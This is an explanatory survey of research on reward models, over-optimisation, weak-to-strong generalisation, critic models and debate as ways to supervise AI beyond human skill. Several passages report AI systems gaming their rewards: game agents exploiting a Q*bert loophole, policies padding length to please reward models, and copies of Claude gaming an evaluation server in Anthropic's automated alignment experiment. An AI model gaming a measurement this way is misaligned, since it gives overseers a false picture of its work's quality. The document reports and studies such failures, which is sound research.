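Video games provide the clearest evidence that a learned reward can rank outputs better than any it was trained on. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues tested a method called T-REX. They recorded twelve plays of each game by agents at various early stages of training and sorted them by score. They then cut short clips from pairs of plays and trained a network to assign a reward to each moment, so that the clip from the better play tended to get the higher total. They hid the on-screen score and the number of lives from the network. Finally, they trained a new agent to maximize the learned reward, without access to the true score or any further comparisons.

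*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* describes D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. The researchers trained a network to copy some demonstrations, varied the share of the copy's actions that were random from 2% to 100%, and assumed that play got worse as it became more random.

| Game | Best example for T-REX | T-REX agent | Best example for D-REX | D-REX agent |
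|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

The agents beat the best example in most games, but each score comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Brown and colleagues also tested the T-REX rewards directly by using them to score plays much better than any in the ranking. The predicted totals followed the true scores closely on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and less closely on the other three games.

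Q\*bert has the largest improvement in the table, but it is poor evidence that the reward models rank well. T-REX's learned reward predicted scores badly, yet its agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the examples showed. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The T-REX rankings for these results came from the games' own scores. When crowd workers compared videos instead, with six votes per pair, the majority agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents trained on the crowd workers' rankings still beat the best examples in five of the eight games. When T-REX learned from human novices' play, ranked by true score, it clearly beat the best novice in three of five games.

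### Why it worked on Breakout and failed on Pong

An excellent game of Breakout contains much the same events as a poor one, but more of the good ones. A reward model that has learned to reward breaking bricks can presumably score each moment of an excellent game about as well as it scores moments in the poorer games it was trained on. Adding up those scores ranks the excellent game higher, so the model doesn't have to recognise excellent play.

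Pong is different because a long game can be a good sign at one skill level and a bad sign at another. Better players lose more slowly when they lose, but may finish sooner when they win. The T-REX examples all came from losing players, and the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. Christiano and colleagues sometimes saw very long rallies when they collected every comparison before training began, and these may have had a similar cause. Mistaken comparisons didn't cause them, because the synthetic judge in that test always followed the true score. Pong was also the only game in the D-REX experiments on which the method did no better than a reward of one point for every moment the agent stayed alive.

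The D-REX researchers proved a condition that guarantees an agent will beat its demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes total at most 1, it is enough that

J_best − J_demo > F + 2E / (1 − γ)

J_best is the true score of the best possible agent, and J_demo is the demonstrator's. F is the largest difference between the trained agent and the best agent in how much of any one feature they accumulate. E is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment of play, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 200 times E. A poor demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, but a large reward error in one situation can break the guarantee, even if no example reached that situation. Agents can also succeed without meeting the condition.

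*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises both methods for relying on a fixed reward, since the new agent may reach states that no demonstration covered. It also questions whether, in more complex tasks, adding randomness always makes play steadily worse.

### Summaries slightly better than the examples

Text has fewer simple quantities for a reward model to add up. Stiennon and colleagues, whose policies beat the human summaries on Reddit, also tested their reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had never seen. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). This is a strong result on unfamiliar outputs, but their quality was roughly the same as in training.

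The improved policy's summaries were harder to compare because they were often close in quality. The reward models agreed with people on 62% of those pairs. ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with people about 57% of the time on the original policy's summaries but only about 50% on the improved policy's, no better than chance. But the researchers had gathered comparisons throughout the project, including some of summaries from the policy they had at the time, so the 62% doesn't show how a reward model would do if all the outputs were better than any it was trained on.

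Labelers also made small edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model had apparently learned that longer summaries are usually better and applied this too broadly.

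A length bias of this size does little harm in a single comparison, but it does much more when a policy can keep adding words. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality improved at first, but as the policies drifted further, people liked their summaries less while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising.

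Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, gaining five more points would take about 23 times as much data. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

### A formula for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against a small model and scored the outputs with the large one.

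Two formulas fitted the results. For best-of-n, the true score was

R = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the average score from the large model, measured in standard deviations, with the starting policy at zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the training method. A larger a makes quality rise faster, and a larger b makes losses grow faster with distance. Gao and colleagues write these constants as α and β, but β already stands for the weight of the drift penalty here.

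For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so every n has a known distance. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at a distance of 2:

| Outputs to choose from | Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
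| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from ten outputs brings most of the benefit, but choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first. The smaller reward model's score for the chosen output keeps rising as the number of outputs grows, so developers who watched only that score would think the outputs were steadily improving.

For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.2, the true score would peak at about 1.5 when d reached 7.4, and return to zero at about d = 20. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, so it was tested on results that had not been used to choose it.

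They attribute most of the downturn to outputs unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Under their assumptions, noise alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful further from the start. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

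Surprisingly, a more capable policy didn't exploit the reward model sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same distance, although the larger one had less to gain. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

The large reward model that served as the true judge in these experiments was far from perfect. When a policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer selected from its first ten was a sponge. The answer selected from a hundred was an absurd description of a tornado, and the answer selected from 30,000 was a pothole. The large reward model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer. The formulas therefore describe how a learned reward departs from its judge's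 standard and don't account for errors in that standard.

Overoptimization also occurs when developers train a policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fitted methods with no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Smaller models extrapolated simple trends such as length more strongly than larger ones. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

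### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so errors about the best outputs matter more than errors about the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much more. They assume that the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and that the reward model assigns the same range of scores, perhaps in the wrong order. Applying their formula with the drift penalty's weight at 0.03 gives these results:

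| Reward model | Random pairs ranked correctly | Trained policy's win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 97% |
| Ranks the top half in reverse order | 75% | 53% |
| Ranks all but the top tenth in reverse order | 19% | 94% |

A reward model that ranks only one pair in five correctly can therefore train a much better policy than one that ranks three in four correctly. But the calculation assumes that equally good outputs always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a reward model that overrates some bad answers because they are long. Errors of that kind may be the ones that put bad answers at the top.

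Their experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no requirements. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which requirements an answer met. GPT-4.1 refined a rubric by comparing two strong answers and adding a requirement that distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until the rubric required them to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

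The original rubrics picked the better answer in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. After four rounds of comparison between strong answers, those figures rose to 68.9% and 49.2%. The researchers counted ties as errors, so scores below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. The results do show that a standard that separates bad answers from decent ones is often little help in comparing better answers.

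Policies trained on the sharper rubrics won more comparisons and improved for longer, although over-optimisation still appeared late in training. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so errors it made in both roles might not show up in the win rates. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written rubrics, rose from 0.30 to 0.35, which is some independent evidence that the answers improved.

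Where a reward model breaks down also depends on which model wrote the outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined best-of-n selection on several tasks, including one in which models write short programs. With one reward model, accuracy at n = 32 was only 1.1 percentage points below its best level for answers from Llama 3 8B, but 17.8 points below for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A value of n that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another. The top-ranked wrong programs looked polished, so a quick check by eye would probably have missed them.

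### What a test score says about training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. It soon became less useful for telling the best models apart. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train language models.

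*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with a harder test built on new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 percentage points lower on the new test. That drop overstates how much harder the individual judgements are, because most questions now set one good answer against three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). A model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would pick the good answer out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

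Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores on the new benchmark and performance in later use. Other researchers have found the link less dependable. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy often predicts a trained model's performance poorly, partly because it counts all mistakes equally. Misranking two answers that the model being trained almost never writes may do no harm, and some errors even help training. The paper's own measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually predicted performance better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

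*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models were generally better, but that how easily a policy could exploit a reward model mattered more than the model's benchmark score. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better in comparisons that corrected for style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition test, though programming results hardly changed.

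Some reward models can fail when the subject or wording changes, even if the answers are no better than those they were trained on. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models trained to rank mathematics answers were right on about 98% of familiar pairs. When the wording changed, ordinary reward models were still right on 92%, but those that derive their scores from a language model's own word probabilities fell to 52%. On other subjects, the ordinary models were right on 56%.

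### What fresh comparisons add

When the policy leaves the range of the old comparisons, developers can collect new ones. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and fit a new reward model at each, the true score becomes

R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The gain from using k stages instead of a single reward model is b × d × log k. In the earlier example, a single reward model took the policy to 1.5 at a distance of 7.4; four stages would take it to about 3.5 over the same distance. If each stage continued to its own peak, k stages would reach k times the original peak.

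That can't be expected to continue, because the formula assumes that a and b never change. In practice, later outputs may be harder to tell apart, and the policy may have less room to improve. Wolf and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after three rounds, even though their simulated judge was right by definition. New comparisons also don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise in each reward model.

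The choice of comparisons matters too. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, to focus human effort where the rewards were least certain. On some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random, perhaps because clips on which the models disagree may also be hard for people to judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also looking at outputs that score unusually high but do badly on an independent check, which would help find errors that all the models share.

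*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested AI judges without such updates by training them on one generation of models' answers and having them grade another's. On mathematics problems, judges trained on weaker models' answers lost more accuracy when grading stronger models' answers than judges trained on stronger answers lost when grading weaker ones. Nearly all the judges trained on stronger answers still did somewhat worse on the weaker ones, so part of the difficulty is that the answers are unfamiliar, not that they are better. These judges could still replace the ones trained on weaker answers, since they graded those answers about as well.

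### How far the rankings have held

In the games Breakout and Enduro, T-REX agents scored about seven times as high as the best example, and the learned rewards also correctly ranked play that was much better than the examples. None of the experiments with text came close. The reward models for summaries recognised small improvements almost as well as people did, but under hard optimisation their scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference. The rubrics were much less accurate on a stronger model's answers than on a weak model's.

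Much of the difference depends on whether the features that separate bad work from mediocre work also separate good work from excellent work. Breaking more bricks is always better in Breakout, but a longer summary is better only up to a point. Judges can correct a reward model that has learned to favor length by comparing summaries on both sides of that point, if they can tell which is better. A reward model trained only on summaries below that point has no information about where it is.

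## Whether a model can learn more than its judges' labels contain

Comparisons may not show where a longer summary stops being better, but a reward model usually starts out as a language model already trained on a great many summaries, so it may already represent fairly well what makes a summary useful. If so, the judges' labels only have to indicate which qualities the judges want, out of the many the model can already recognise. The labels might do this even if many of them are wrong.

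What a model learned before it was trained on ratings could help with errors that averaging the ratings can't remove. Suppose a beginner in Spanish marks sentences as correct or incorrect and gets every subjunctive wrong. A model trained on millions of Spanish sentences may already represent correct Spanish, which fits most of the beginner's labels. But "what a beginner would accept" fits all of them, so whether the model ends up better than its judges depends on which rule it learns.

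### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human judges. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, and it made some mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those labels and, for comparison, a second copy of the larger model on correct answers. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest.

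Researchers speak of weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model, or student, outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues measure it as the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a larger, more modern vision model. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the student model trained on its labels was right 64.2% of the time. The same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, the ceiling for this comparison. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, or 41.5%. If a supervisor's skill strictly limited its student's, this share could never rise above zero.

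The researchers varied the size of both the supervisor and the student, an almost direct way to measure a ceiling. On 22 language tasks, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is right, larger students generally did better with the same supervisor. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while those with supervisors closer to their own size sometimes recovered over 40%. With the same chess supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.

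Students did much worse at reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, in which models had to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. For example, if a supervisor picked the preferred answer 60% of the time and the ceiling was 70%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would pick it 61% of the time. Leike, who worked on the study, later called the reward-modelling curves "mostly flat", meaning that a much larger student gained little from the same labels.

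Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which is good evidence that a supervisor's skill isn't a strict ceiling. But on reward modelling they fell far short of what they could do with better labels, and Burns and colleagues leave open why the students did so much better on the language tasks. They also didn't train policies against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the small improvement would persist under over-optimisation.

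### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited examples, a student model trained to match its supervisor's labels should eventually match the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples.

To make disagreement easier, the researchers mixed the student's own answers into its training target:

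target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

The researchers set α as high as 0.75. At that setting, a student that answers 1 where the label is 0 gets a target of 0.75, so training favours its answer over the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked everywhere, though. On reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

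The kind of mistake also mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced a supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, students could do much better, as expected if random errors average out. When they wrote the supervisor's label into each question, making it trivial to copy, students recovered about 0.2% of the gap, and the method that mixed in the student's own answers recovered only about 5%.

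*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains this mathematically for simple linear models, which inherit only the errors they can represent. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of their error, so a judge's accuracy doesn't determine how good the student will be. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show whether a student will improve on its supervisor. A few correct answers can show this, but developers may not have any for tasks beyond every available judge.

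Human judges could be worse supervisors than small models of similar accuracy. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, so future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The student models in their experiments had no such practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and the larger students copied fewer of them. The result with the labels written into the questions suggests that a student might gain little from a judge it can predict perfectly.

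The students' training data probably also included human work at the level the researchers wanted from them, such as science questions much like those in the tests. No such examples would exist for a model meant to surpass everyone. The photograph experiment is less open to this objection, because the vision model had not been trained on labelled images before AlexNet supervised it. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models.

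*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that stronger models trained on weaker models' outputs learned to copy the mistakes in them, and that the weaker models' accuracy limited their own.

### A gap that almost closed

The largest reported improvement comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on a dataset of chats. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

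However, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. The nine copies of Claude had access to an evaluation server that needed the right answers to calculate the share recovered. They could use its scores to choose methods that suited this dataset, much as a policy can learn to suit a particular reward model. Anthropic acknowledges that the copies gamed the measurement in ways it hadn't anticipated.

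*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that student models trained on weak labels still generally do worse than those trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when new examples differ from the training data. It proposes training a model to predict, from internal activity, which labels to trust.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can avoid many wrong labels by asking people to judge only problems they find easy. They then have to hope that a model trained on those judgements can also judge harder work.

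Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained evaluators to score each step of a solution, using only problems from the three easier levels. They then generated many solutions to each test problem and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy across all levels with 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% for an unweighted vote among 256. The evaluators helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

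Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators as reward models, with less success on the hard problems. In two experiments, accuracy on the two hardest levels rose from 12.2% to 14.9% and from 14.9% to 16.0%. Training on the easy problems' final answers, without an evaluator, raised it to 14.1% and 15.3%, respectively. The test contained about 260 hard problems, so the model solved only about two more in each experiment when the evaluator and the hard questions were added. This is weak evidence that a policy can use such a reward model to learn harder mathematics, although the evaluators were clearly useful for choosing among solutions.

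An evaluator trained on introductory programming problems raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7% by choosing among 16 attempts. On the harder competition problems, the model's success rose from zero to three problems out of 100.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions improved performance on hard questions 70% to 100% as much as training on hard ones did. The benefit may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large, and the models may have memorised some of the hard answers. Burns and colleagues found a clearer limit in chess. Training on puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 1,300 improved play on somewhat harder puzzles, often rated 1,500 or more, but not on those rated above 2,000. All the labels in that experiment were correct, so judges' mistakes can't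 explain the limit.

### Training with no human labels

If a model already represents good work, developers might not need people to label examples at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label examples for themselves. Their method searches for labels that score highly on

score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. If the model has labelled "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true, it can more easily predict the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests". The penalty for contradictions stops the model from, for example, labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had found.

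| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The outside labels were correct answers, except on helpfulness and harmlessness, where each label came from one person. The model's advantage on those two is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined the right choice as the majority view of four people. A model can predict a majority better than a single rater can by removing noise, without detecting anything that people in general miss.

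The blog posts are better evidence that a model can judge more accurately than people. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% without any outside labels. It did worse when given human labels as examples. But there were only 48 of these labels, and 53.8% were right, which is barely better than guessing. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model could learn from moderately good judges.

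Wen and colleagues also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on human labels and the other using one trained on the pretrained model's own labels. The two did equally well on average. The version without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both versions, so the comparison could miss any fault that this reward model did not detect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same labelling method to moral judgements and reports accuracy of 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

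The method can't discover a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to pick the better poem in each pair without telling it about this preference. The model did no better than guessing. Human labels would still be useful here, even from people who can't write poetry.

A model may also settle on the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard tests make these methods look better than they are, because truth is usually the most prominent difference between the test examples. When they tested whether the methods could identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also did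 worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when some questions had no definite answer. Neither training on easy labelled examples nor combining that training with methods that use no labels reliably solved these problems. Most of the tests used a model with eight billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

### Drawing out ability and creating it

One objection to these results is that ratings only draw out abilities a model already has. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that pretrained models can solve as many problems as their further-trained versions, or even more, if both get enough attempts. This was true even when the further training rewarded answers that had been checked for correctness. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises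 its success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful, but it could already produce the solution before that training.

The objection that training only draws out pretrained skills doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot couldn't do a backflip before training, and T-REX's agents started without the skills they later used to outperform their examples. They learned by practising, with a reward fitted to comparisons or rankings that gave better attempts higher scores.

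Language models could learn this way too. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If judges can recognise a good step, and training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model would complete the proof about 35% of the time. No realistic number of attempts would have revealed this ability before training, though whether training created it or drew it out is partly a matter of definition.

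A model may be able to learn an ability from human text that no person has. For example, a model learned patterns that let it guess a blogger's sex better than the annotators could, without anyone explaining how. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to draw out than those people have demonstrated in writing, but the photograph experiment shows that they can be drawn out.

Labels can't elicit a strategy that human text doesn't contain even implicitly. The model has to find such a strategy through practice, and it needs a signal that shows when it is making progress. A reward model may not be enough, because its standard for good work also comes largely from people. A language model trained on all the Go commentary published before 2016 would presumably have learned what experts considered a good move. Even if labels had elicited that concept perfectly, the model could have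 rated AlphaGo's move 37 poorly, as the experts did.

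## Whether assistance lets judges rate work beyond their own reach

Developers can help judges make fewer mistakes rather than hope that a model will perform well despite them. Leike proposed using AI to help people evaluate tasks they can't evaluate alone. If this works, the limit on what AI can learn from human ratings depends on how well people judge with help, and it could rise as the help improves.

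### Critiques that point to a bug

A judge can usually confirm a fault more easily than find it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues therefore trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to quote parts of ChatGPT's code and comment on what is wrong with them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Training a critic on human ratings raises the original problem, because a rater who can't find a bug may not know whether a critique has found it. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. Inserting a bug is much easier than finding one, so people can set tests they would probably fail themselves.

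For comparison, contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, but a person had already caught all of those, so this result doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds mistakes that people miss. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the relevant Python libraries.

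CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Those who edited caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, with fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to remove bad comments.

False alarms can cancel the benefit of a critic. Suppose a judge compares a flawed answer with a sound one, believes every criticism, and guesses if the critic flags both answers or neither. If the critic's errors on the two answers are independent, the judge picks the sound one with probability

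1/2 + (share of flawed answers flagged − share of sound answers flagged) / 2

A critic that flags 60% of flawed answers and 33% of sound ones would make the judge right about 64% of the time. The unaided labelers described earlier, who found 27% of planted flaws, would do about as well if they guessed whenever they missed a flaw and never raised a false alarm.

McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's critiques longer. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. They don't know which balance would train the best policy, because they couldn't afford to collect ratings and train a policy at each setting. They also warn that critics may give judges new, consistent biases, which collecting more ratings wouldn't average out.

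In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did so for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some contractors may have believed a wrong critique. It still suggests that real training data contains mistakes that a second person seldom catches unaided.

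### Rating a book one passage at a time

Sometimes a judge has the skill to rate a piece of work but not the time. Few people could read a whole novel for each summary they rated, so Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split the task into smaller ones. Their books averaged over 100,000 words. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. At each level, labelers compared two summaries of the same short input. Collecting each judgement from someone who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

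To test the models, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models'. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and over 15% scored five, scores that some human summaries also received. The model had learned to write passable summaries of whole books from ratings of parts, given by people who hadn't read the whole book, but its average score was still far below the human writers'.

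The project also compared learning from ratings with imitation more fairly than the earlier work on Reddit posts, because the same trained labelers wrote the examples and made the comparisons. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained only to imitate 20,000 human summaries. Each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary.

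Splitting a task works badly when quality depends on the whole. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level would see only the mistaken summary, so a new summary that repeated the proposal would look accurate. If a detail has a 90% chance of being summarized correctly at each of four levels, it has about a 66% chance of being correct in the final summary.

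Wu and colleagues found that their book summaries often read like lists of events. A character's growing resentment may appear only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and a clue in a mystery may seem irrelevant until the last chapter. More careful raters wouldn't solve this, because the chapter summaries they see leave out the evidence they need.

### Debate before a weaker judge

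In the debate method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should only have to settle the points in dispute. In some later experiments, debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, but the gains were smaller when the judge could see everything. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters giving the judge missing evidence.

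Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate while hiding only the correct verdict from the judge. Each judge was a language model weaker than the one it judged. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. A critic running on the same model decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued its position. After two rounds of speeches, the judge ruled on whether the answer was correct. In the main baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued alone.

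The tasks were 976 programming problems, whose solutions the researchers checked with tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

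| Debating model | Judge | Task | Share the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points |

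With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so extra computing power doesn't explain the gain there.

In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters because wrong approvals do more harm in training than wrong rejections. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet it improved as much as any judge on the programming problems. That is good evidence that criticism can help a judge on problems it can't solve.

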